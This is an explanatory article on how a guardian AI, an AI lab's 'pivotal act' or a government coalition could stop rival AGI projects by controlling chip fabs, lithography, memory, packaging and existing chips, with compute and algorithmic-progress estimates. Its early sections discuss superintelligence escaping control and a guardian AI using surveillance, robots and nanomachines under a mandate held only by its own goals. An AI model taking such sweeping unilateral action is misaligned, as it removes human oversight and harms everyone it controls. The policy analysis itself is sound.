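# Controlling chip factories, installed AI chips and ordinary computers to stop a rival AGI

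## Who would block a rival AGI, and why aim at the hardware?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches humans in all cognitive domains. A superintelligence would substantially outperform humans in all of them. Some researchers expect the first superintelligence to escape human control unless its builders first solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI goals that people can safely live with. Persuading one company to hold back does little to prevent this, since another company or country can carry on. Several proposals therefore give one agent, called a blocker, the job of stopping every rival project in the world until it is safe to continue.

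An AI system, an AI developer or a group of governments could try to block a rival AGI. Many proposals for doing this target the hardware, because AI runs on physical machines that somebody has to manufacture, house and supply with electricity.

### The candidates

The guardian AI is the oldest of these ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sketched one in 2001 in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* under the name "Sysop Scenario", after the system operator who administers a computer. A friendly superintelligence would become the underlying operating system of the whole Solar System. He argued that if each new AI instead founded its own independent community, most of these AIs might be benign, but sooner or later one would be an aggressor and would swallow everyone who was not already behind another superintelligence's defences. To prevent this,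 the Sysop would have to keep a presence everywhere, even among people who had refused all new technology, so that nobody could create an AI to torment on a home computer.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a more modest version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011). He imagined a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance, a large force of robots, and links to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. Its programmed goals would include a strong inhibition against changing those goals and a duty to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. It would also have to stop people from developing any technology that could keep it from doing the rest of its job, and a rival AGI is the most obvious example. In *Should Humanity Build a Global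 AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel (2012) allowed for a nanny that holds back the "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, either for good or until people know how to manage it.

Critics asked Goertzel how his AI nanny would notice somebody building something smarter than itself. He compared it to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. That person can supervise only by being in the room, so his answer depends on surveillance at least as much as on intelligence.

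An AI developer could also do the blocking if it reached AGI first. This is usually called a "pivotal act". The article *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a wiki-style site that explained ideas from alignment research, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and describes it as upsetting the current gameboard. One of its examples is a limited AGI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, preferably for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. It lists a world government with a strong monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as only a borderline case. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term dates from 2015 and spread after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021.

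Governments are the remaining candidate. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts AI training and tracks AI chips. They want a coalition because they estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

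### What "melt all GPUs" was meant to show

The best-known example of a pivotal act is an AGI melting or burning all the GPUs in the world. Engineers first designed GPUs (graphics processing units) to draw images for video games, but the chips also turned out to suit AI. Here the term means AI hardware in general. The AGI would build self-replicating nanomachines to find and destroy the chips.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave burning all GPUs as an example, not as a plan. He called it a "mild overestimate" of the power that a blocker would need. He did not want to do it because the nanomachines would have to work in the open world, and an AGI that could be trusted with that would be needlessly hard to build. He also wanted an example that he could disown. Every pivotal act he knew of was far outside what people will discuss as acceptable policy, and with this one he could tell an indignant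 reader that he was not advocating it.

The example can be used to test a proposal for safe AI by asking whether the resulting system could shut down all the world's GPUs. If it could not, Yudkowsky thinks it is probably too weak to prevent somebody else from building a dangerous AGI six months or three years later. If it could, he doubts that it would be easy to align. He concludes that no act is strong enough to prevent a dangerous AGI yet weak enough that its weakness makes it safe.

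Read literally, the slogan would mean taking the graphics card out of every gaming PC, but it doesn't cover the chips that factories make the following year. Yudkowsky's fuller statement of what would count as pivotal is more exact on both points. The machines would melt the GPU farms and prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. AGI development would then stay suspended until somebody deliberately lifted the block. A single GPU in a single computer would still be allowed, because the target is chips working together. This limit is very low compared with the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would let people keep as many as sixteen top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, outside monitored facilities.

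### Why chips, and not algorithms or people

An AI developer gets better systems by using better chips, using more of them for longer, and improving the algorithms that turn computation into capability. This breakdown comes from *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Improvements in algorithms depend on the people who invent them.

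Algorithms make a poor target for a blocker, because once a researcher has published a method, anyone can copy it for free and no one can withdraw it. People are easier to find, but it is unclear how many of them matter. Judging by the staff of the top companies, the companion page estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people have the rare skills needed to improve AI algorithms, but it also notes that the world has tens of millions of software engineers. It proposes legal bans on some research, reasoning that most scientists do not want to break the law. Such a ban can slow a field, but a blocker still could not be sure that nobody was working in private.

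Chips are different because they are physical objects. A government can count them, tax them, put them behind a fence, or notice that a warehouse is using as much electricity as a small town. An Nvidia H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, cost around $30,000 and drew roughly as much power as an average American home. Its cooling and power needs suit it to a data centre, a building that houses computers in bulk. According to the same page, AI chips do AI work tens to thousands of times faster than the general-purpose processors in consumer computers, so a rival without them is at a large disadvantage. Only a few firms can make them.

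The strategy's weak point is that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given result. If a blocker controls hardware but leaves research alone, the hardware it must control gets closer to an ordinary computer each year. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict both hardware and research.

### From a chip to a training cluster

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer and cuts it into chips. For an AI chip, the manufacturer then mounts stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, because the processor is idle while it waits for data. Server makers put several of these chips, often eight, into one machine. Operators stack the machines in racks, add cooling, and join them with special high-speed cables and switches to form a cluster.

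The network lets the chips work as one machine. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In a simple form of training, every chip holds a copy of the model, processes a different slice of the data, and calculates how to change each parameter to improve the model's answers slightly. The chips exchange and average these changes, update their copies, and repeat the process on new data a huge number of times. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the chips also have to exchange partial results within each step. Ten thousand AI chips, each in its own box, are therefore much less useful for training than the same chips in one hall, which is also why Yudkowsky's ceiling of one networked GPU makes sense.

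Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its parameters. Inference runs the finished model without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot answers a question. Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, so a cap on large clusters may prevent a rival from training a new model but do little to stop one who obtains a finished model.

The basic unit in all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Engineers give the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s, a million billion, when it stores each number in sixteen binary digits. Because AI chips come in many models, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is rough because it leaves out how much memory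 a chip has and how quickly it exchanges data with neighbouring chips.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At a nominal 10^15 FLOP/s, one H100 would need four billion seconds, or about 127 years, to do that much computation. A thousand H100s would need 46 days, and in practice longer, because real clusters reach only part of their nominal speed. A rival with few chips can therefore do the same training as a larger rival by taking longer, until the wait becomes impractical.

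### New chips, existing chips and everything else

A blocker who targets hardware has to deal with three layers. The flow is the new AI chips leaving the fabs, and controlling it means controlling a few factories and their suppliers. The stock is the AI chips that already exist, in data centres, in storage or in transit, and controlling it means finding chips scattered around the world. The third layer is ordinary computers, the gaming PCs, laptops, phones and office servers that people bought for other reasons and that can also do some AI work. Controlling these would bring the blocker into people's homes.

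The obvious objection to melting GPUs is that the fabs would make more. If a blocker destroyed every AI chip on Earth but left the fabs standing, new chips would be on sale within months, because the engineers would still have their skills and demand would be higher than ever. Destroying the fabs as well would cause a longer delay. According to the companion page to the Yudkowsky and Soares book, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the advanced chip supply chain. But at the end of that decade the world would have its fabs again, along with ten more years of research into algorithms, and by then any surviving old server farms might be enough for an AGI.

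A ten-year delay would give someone who expects catastrophe within two years at least five times as long to work on alignment, and they might accept that, but it is still only a delay. In *AGI Ruin*, the time limit exists because weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI as time passes. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can. He argues that even if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the limit, unless progress in both hardware and software came to a severe halt across the whole Earth. Arbital makes the same distinction with another deck of cards, in which the aces are superintelligences. A joker that prevents any ace from ever being drawn makes an important difference, while a card that makes the dealer one per cent slower does not.

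So melting the chips is the short part of the job. The blocker then has to watch for new fabs and clusters until someone decides that the danger is over. It also has to maintain a definition of what it forbids, since chip designers would have every reason to make something useful that falls just outside it. Some commentators on Yudkowsky's example have concluded that any real pivotal act turns whoever performs it into a kind of world government. This seems right for a blocker that relies on force alone, but one that controls a few essential factories and can decline to make the chips might need less power.

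### How far each blocker could reach

An AI that could find every GPU on the planet and melt it without hurting anyone could find and melt nearly anything else. Its mandate might cover only AI hardware, but only its own goals would hold it to that mandate. Controlling home computers would be hardly harder for such a guardian AI than controlling data centres. The difficulty would be making the guardian trustworthy. Yudkowsky compares a running AGI of this power to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as people actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

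Goertzel is more hopeful. He thinks the really hard problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself into something vastly smarter, and his nanny AI would be forbidden to do that. He regards the remaining work as very difficult but ordinary science and engineering. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that a safe nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of a fully friendly AI. The dispute is about whether the danger comes from self-improvement or from capability itself. If Yudkowsky is right that the job requires dangerous capability, a ban on self-improvement removes only part of the risk.

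An AI developer that performs a pivotal act would rely on the same sort of machine, but as a company it would also be under a government's jurisdiction. That government could seize the system as soon as the act became visible, or earlier. Andrew Critch warns in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a lab known to intend a pivotal act would create a lot of fear.

States already have courts, police, customs officers and armies, but they lack information about AI projects. To get it, the coalition that Scher and colleagues describe would depend on intelligence agencies, mandatory reporting, power consumption records, whistleblowers and inspectors with physical access to the chips. Against a country that refused to cooperate, it would start with export controls and sanctions, and go as far as disrupting a project if necessary. These methods work best when the targets are large, expensive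 and few. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that states could probably detect and monitor every relevant data centre as long as training a cutting-edge AI takes more than 100,000 chips, a figure from 2025. It adds that plans that don't rely on this condition would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

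## How much computing power would a rival need?

Training a leading model in 2025 took 100,000 chips, but nobody knows how much computing power an AGI would need. If the answer is 10^27 FLOP, a blocker could concentrate on a modest number of very large data centres. If it is 10^22 FLOP, a single H100 could train it in four months, and the blocker would have to worry about individual chips. Serious people defend answers near both ends, based on the largest models that companies have trained, estimates of how much computation a human brain does, or arguments that an undiscovered method would need very little.

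### The largest training runs so far

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a database of the computation used to train AI models. In September 2026 it still listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at its nominal speed would take 58 days to do that much computation. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about a twenty-fourth as much. Epoch estimates that the computation used in the largest language-model runs has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

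Most of these figures are outsiders' estimates. If a developer reveals the size of the model and its training data, or the number of chips and the length of the training run, Epoch AI can calculate the total. Otherwise it compares the model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose computation it knows. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known totals. Epoch does not use it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because that extra work raises their scores. Many of the strongest recent models are reasoning models, so Grok 4 may hold the record partly because outsiders know more about xAI's hardware. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but that is a guess.

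Anyone who uses these figures to estimate what AGI needs is assuming that AGI will come from today's methods, at today's scale or some multiple of it, and the figures don't show what that multiple would be. They are also only a loose guide to ability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that GPT-5 reached similar performance about a month later with around a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. So one company used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but a more careful one could have used less.

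In another respect the figure is too low, because it covers only the final training run and not the experiments that taught the developer how to do it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably used more computation overall than GPT-4.5 despite its smaller final run. A rival who had to rediscover the training method would need many times the computation of the final run, but one who could copy it would not.

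The number of possible rivals also grows quickly. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with over 10^26 FLOP. Epoch projected that, if trends continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### What a brain does

The human brain is the one general intelligence that everybody agrees exists, so it is an obvious thing to measure. Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to match what a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

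The method Carlsmith trusted most counts the brain's signals. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each carries on average 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second in total. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the whole brain needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also scaled up to the whole brain from parts of the visual system that AI systems can already imitate, which gave him weak evidence that this range is not much too low. He based an upper bound on the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy that physics requires a computer to spend to erase one bit of information.

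Joe Carlsmith concluded in a 2020 report that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He called the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and noted that he is not a neuroscientist.

On the 10^15 estimate, one H100 could do as much arithmetic as a person's brain. But Carlsmith assumed that the computer would have all the memory it needed and could move data without delay, whereas real computers have limited memory and take time to move data. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for example, did not have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strength of every synapse in his brain simulation, so his program had to work out the wiring again at every time step.

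The estimate is also for running a mind, and training one can take far more computation. The image classifier ResNet-152, for example, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. One way to estimate training compute from the brain is to treat a person's first 31 years, about a billion seconds, as the training run. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 10^24 FLOP, 500 times less than Grok 4's training compute. Carlsmith's wider range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

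GPT-4 used about twenty times the middle figure but did not match an adult human's full range of abilities. Either the methods behind it were much less efficient than the brain's, or the comparison leaves out something important, such as what evolution had already built into the newborn. People who take the first possibility most seriously expect a route to AGI that needs far less computing power.

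### A method that nobody has found yet

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends an old scenario that he calls "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within days, weeks or months, using very little computation. He expects this to come from a method that works more like the brain, not from large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, because he thinks they get almost all their ability from imitating human text. He guesses that a human-level AI of the brain-like kind would need something like one gaming GPU, even to train it from scratch.

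Byrnes starts with the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as more or less a single learning algorithm that begins in a random state. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the small human genome, and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design, unmodified, enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that the underlying method is simple enough for a few researchers to find by experimenting with small models.

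He had worked out the numbers in an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He started from Carlsmith's count of signals, trimmed the top of the range, and called 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, does about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He also argued that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is about 12 gigabytes, which would fit on the card, so if he is right, the memory problem is mostly solved.

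A commenter on the post objected that the brain's signals are highly sparse, with only a few connections active at any moment, and that GPUs run such circuits very differently from a brain. A GPU reaches its advertised speed on large, dense blocks of numbers and runs much slower when it has to fetch scattered ones.

The larger disagreement is over whether anyone will find such a method soon. Critics point out that neuroscience, though an old field, has not found the brain's core algorithm. They add that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models, have matched but not clearly beaten it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Byrnes's side can reply that those alternatives all learn in much the same way and so share the same limits. The brain shows that a very efficient learner is possible, but not how soon people could build one, and nobody has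 run an experiment that would settle whether a gaming card is enough. If it is, restricting only AI chips would not stop a rival.

### How quickly the requirement falls

Even if a blocker knew how much computing power a rival needs today, that amount would fall as algorithms improve. Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If that computation falls threefold each year, a training run that needs 3,000 chips for a month today will need 1,000 chips for the same length of time a year from now.

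The best-known figure, 3x, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts each model's performance from its number of parameters, the amount of text it learned from, and its date. They attributed any improvement over time that parameters and text didn't explain to better methods. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates close to 3x, including a guess of about 4x from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

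The 2024 estimate is out of date. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its data end before the first reasoning models. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which a co-author of the study now calls clearly false. He accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Long-run measurement is difficult because models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project by Epoch AI with money from Google DeepMind, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. They then related capability to the training computation F:

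C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from using more computation with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. Measuring k requires families of models that differ only in size. The estimate uses three, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year, or e^(0.297/0.168).

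Because the formula divides by k, a small error in k makes a large difference to the result. Llama 2 alone gives about 4x a year and Llama 3.1 about 20x. Ho and colleagues report a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Their central estimate rose to 9x when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

The highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its author, Aaron Scher, is also the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty. He studied the narrower question of how quickly others can reach a capability with less computation once somebody has reached it. For each of about a dozen levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less computation than any before them. On the median line, the computation needed fell 16x a year. An average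 weighted by his own judgement of how much each level should count gave about 60x.

The individual lines varied from about 2x a year to about 30,000x. A commenter took this as proof that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Scher reran the numbers without them and got 16x and 44x, and the commenter withdrew the objection about those models. The later models may still look better than they are, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and some test questions leak into the training data. Overall, Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2x and 200x. His critic's forecast for one capability level worked out at about 13x, so they disagreed more about the method than about the pace.

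A rival could need less computing power to catch up with an existing AGI than to build the first one. One way to catch up is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities using 3% of the original's training computation. Distillation requires an existing model, so the fastest rates apply best if one project has already built an AGI that a rival can query or steal.

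Epoch AI's essay estimates that efficiency improves about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, but it questions what such rates measure. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10x a year it would be about a million times more efficient, although the two are not so different in design. Better training data probably accounts for much of the gain.

Scale may account for much of the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared small models that used the transformer with ones that used an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the gap would exceed 20,000, but that figure is shaky because it extrapolates far beyond the scales reported here. The pattern suggests that a method that saves a lot of computing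 on a huge run may save little on a small one. It also suggests that some of what people call algorithmic progress happened because developers kept buying more chips. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further and argues that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared without cheaper computing, since researchers could not have paid for the trial and error behind them.

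### A worked example

Suppose a rival wants to match Grok 4, which took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but can manage only 10^24 FLOP. That is about what sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could do in two years at nominal speed. The computation needed to match Grok 4 would have to fall by a factor of 500. If it falls by a factor of r every year, this takes log 500 / log r years, or about 5.7 years at 3x a year. For a rival with one H100 and one year, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, it would have to fall by a factor of nearly 17,000.

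| Yearly fall in computation needed | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until one H100 for a year is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 10x | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 | 2.4 |

These estimates count from July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. If the computing power needed to match Grok 4 falls 60x a year, sixteen chips would be enough by early 2027 and one chip by the end of that year. At 3x a year, the slowest rate in the table, the dates are 2031 and 2034. Even that rate is fast by the standards of treaties. Rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade, and after ten years at 3x, one surviving H100 could train a model equivalent to Grok 4 in a little over three months.

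These estimates are for matching Grok 4 on sixteen chips, which need not mean building an AGI. If AGI needs 100 times as much computation as Grok 4 did, the wait is 4.2 years longer at 3x a year and 1.1 years longer at 60x. The starting point may also be too high. GPT-5 is some evidence that a developer could already have matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the computation, which would shorten the wait by 1.5 years at 3x and about five months at 60x.

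The fast rates also can't last. Ten years at 60x a year would cut the computation needed to train Grok 4 to less than a billion FLOP, which an H100 does in under a microsecond. No one knows at what point the rate would slow, but the work on scale suggests that it would slow as training runs get smaller, as they do in the table.

Researchers measured all these rates while companies were spending billions on experiments, chips were plentiful, and much of the work was public. A blocker that cut off new chips would make experiments more expensive, and a ban on algorithm research would leave fewer people to run them. Progress would presumably be slower than in the table, but no one has measured how much slower. Even so, a rival could spend years applying methods that are already published.

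### Computation used after training

A legal limit on training computation works best if a model's abilities are fixed by the time training ends. Reasoning models weaken that assumption, because they do better when they spend more computation on each answer. Epoch's essay cites an estimate that, on science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with about ten times as much computation.

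Developers also shifted effort to post-training, the stage after pre-training in which a model practises particular tasks. This made GPT-5 more capable than GPT-4.5 even though its final training run used less computing power. A limit set between the two runs would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale up post-training, so such a limit may be least effective just after a new technique appears.

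The computation is also harder to count. Developers often use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and the usual totals include only the smaller model's training. Regulators who relied on those totals would miss most of the computation.

Extra computation at answering time still needs chips. If a dangerous task takes weeks of reasoning by thousands of copies of a model, a rival with sixteen chips can't do it, whatever method produced the model. Scher and his critic disagreed about how much this matters. They agreed that the tasks models can do today cost so little to run that the expense would stop nobody if any of those tasks were catastrophic. The critic thought that models were still far from being able to do catastrophic tasks, and that running costs do matter for the hardest useful tasks.

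That cost is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year for frontier models, because of cheaper hardware, competition and better algorithms. A rival who stole a finished AGI could therefore run it on less hardware each year.

A cap on chips would still limit how much work that rival's AGI could do. If Carlsmith's middle estimate is right and memory is not the limit, sixteen H100s could run about sixteen minds at human speed, and a large training cluster of 100,000 H100s could run about 100,000.

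## Which steps in chipmaking could a blocker close?

Few companies can make AI chips, whether a rival needs sixteen or a hundred thousand. An AI chip passes through design, lithography, a logic fab, packaging with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and server assembly. A step that no producer can avoid is a chokepoint. It is narrow if few companies control it and a substitute would take years, and porous if many companies control it or a substitute already exists. A blocker also has to consider what else closing a step would stop, because some of these steps are also used to make phones, cars and laptops.

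### Design

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia had sold about half of all units by late 2025, and these provided over 66% of the computing capacity. Most of these companies own no chip factories and send their designs to a manufacturer. They design the chips with specialised software, whose suppliers include Cadence and Synopsys, according to MacroPolo, the archived site of an American think tank on China.

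Blocking chip design would stop very little at first. A fab that already has a chip's masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, can keep printing the chip without the designer's help. The effect would come later, because designs would stop improving. Scher and colleagues want to ban the design of more efficient AI chips, since a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. At that pace, a data centre with the same computing capacity would need less than a fifth of the power after five years.

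### Lithography machines

Lithography prints the circuit pattern on the wafer, one layer at a time. The processors in leading AI chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for their finest layers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Inside each machine, a laser heats tin droplets until they give off the light, and mirrors carry it to the mask and then to the wafer. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf the laser, both in Germany, while an ASML subsidiary in California makes the light source. A blocker that controlled any one of these companies could stop new EUV machines. ASML counts 5,100 suppliers in its *Strategic report*, most of them presumably easier to replace than Zeiss.

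ASML sold roughly 300 EUV machines from 2018 to the end of 2025, few enough for a blocker to keep a list of them. ASML's *Financial performance* reports sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. ASML also sold 279 of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about €240 million each.

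That list is getting longer. DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026), a Turkish trade report, forecasts that ASML will make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, and calculates from the company's plans that it could make 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. That would nearly double the world's total in three years. Customers want even more, and some are asking about deliveries in 2030.

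A newcomer would need a long time to copy these machines. ASML spent almost ten years on its latest generation, which prints finer patterns, before a customer received a machine that met the full specification. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* similarly allows a decade or more for copying the whole supply chain. Lithography is therefore the narrowest chokepoint. However, closing ASML's factory would stop only new machines from being made, and the 300 or so already in fabs would keep working.

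### Logic fabs

A logic fab makes the processor itself. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has around 90% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from its 5 nm family of processes, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. The main one is in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and another is in Arizona. Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs, and a rival that lost access to TSMC would turn to them first.

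TSMC, an experienced chipmaker, took more than four years to bring its Arizona fab from announcement in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024. It had its own engineers, ASML's machines and the American government's support. A country without those advantages would need much longer.

Closing the advanced fabs would stop production of far more than AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used much of the rest, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than those four companies combined. The AI share is rising because Nvidia's next generation moves to 3 nm. Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast* that AI chips would take at most about 40% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm capacity by 2027. Even at that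 level, shutting the fabs to stop AI chips would also cut off most of the world's new phone processors.

### Memory, packaging and servers

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They stack memory chips and connect the layers, which is hard even for companies that have made memory for decades. Samsung, one of the largest memory makers in the world, needed more than a year to get one recent generation of HBM approved for Nvidia's chips.

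Almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes into AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the four American designers accounted for about 90% of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025, and 97% in the last quarter of that year. Closing the HBM lines would hardly affect phones. It might even make them cheaper, because the companies that make HBM also make ordinary memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and demand from AI pushed up the price of that memory in 2025.

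Advanced packaging is almost as specific to AI. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the processor and the HBM side by side on a thin, very densely wired piece of silicon, because conventional packaging can't connect them closely enough. The four designers used about 87% of TSMC's capacity in 2025. But packaging is easier to expand than lithography. TSMC raised its capacity from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month during 2025, and other companies, such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States, already package chips. A blocker who closed only TSMC's packaging lines might gain a year or two.

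The last step, server assembly, would be hard to close. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most AI servers in factories in several countries, and many other electronics companies could learn to do it. A blocker could use this step to record serial numbers and destinations, but closing it would not hold back a determined rival who already had the chips.

A blocker who wants to spare other industries would target HBM and packaging, while one who wants the closure to last would target lithography. Advance notice would weaken either closure by giving buyers time to stockpile. American controls on HBM exports to China took effect at the end of December 2024, and Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers that month.

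### Cutting off a fab without closing it

A fab cannot run for long without outside supplies and support. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could take control of the company by force, because its fabs need constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and diagnosis. The light-sensitive coatings for EUV, for example, come mostly from a few Japanese firms and spoil after some months, so a fab can't store ten years' supply.

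ASML's machines need continuing support. Services and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's sales, though this overstates the dependence because some of the money paid for extra speed rather than repairs. The machines are delicate, and ASML's finance chief notes that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter. ASML's engineers diagnose faults at customers' fabs, and the company collects used parts and reuses 90% of them. A coalition that controlled the suppliers could therefore disable a fab in a country it did not control by withholding service and parts. Unlike bombing the fab, this would let the coalition restart it later.

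A blocker may also be able to do this remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could shut off its EUV machines remotely. Neither company has shown publicly how this would work or how long the machines would stay off. If the report is right, ASML alone could stop nearly all of the world's advanced chipmaking.

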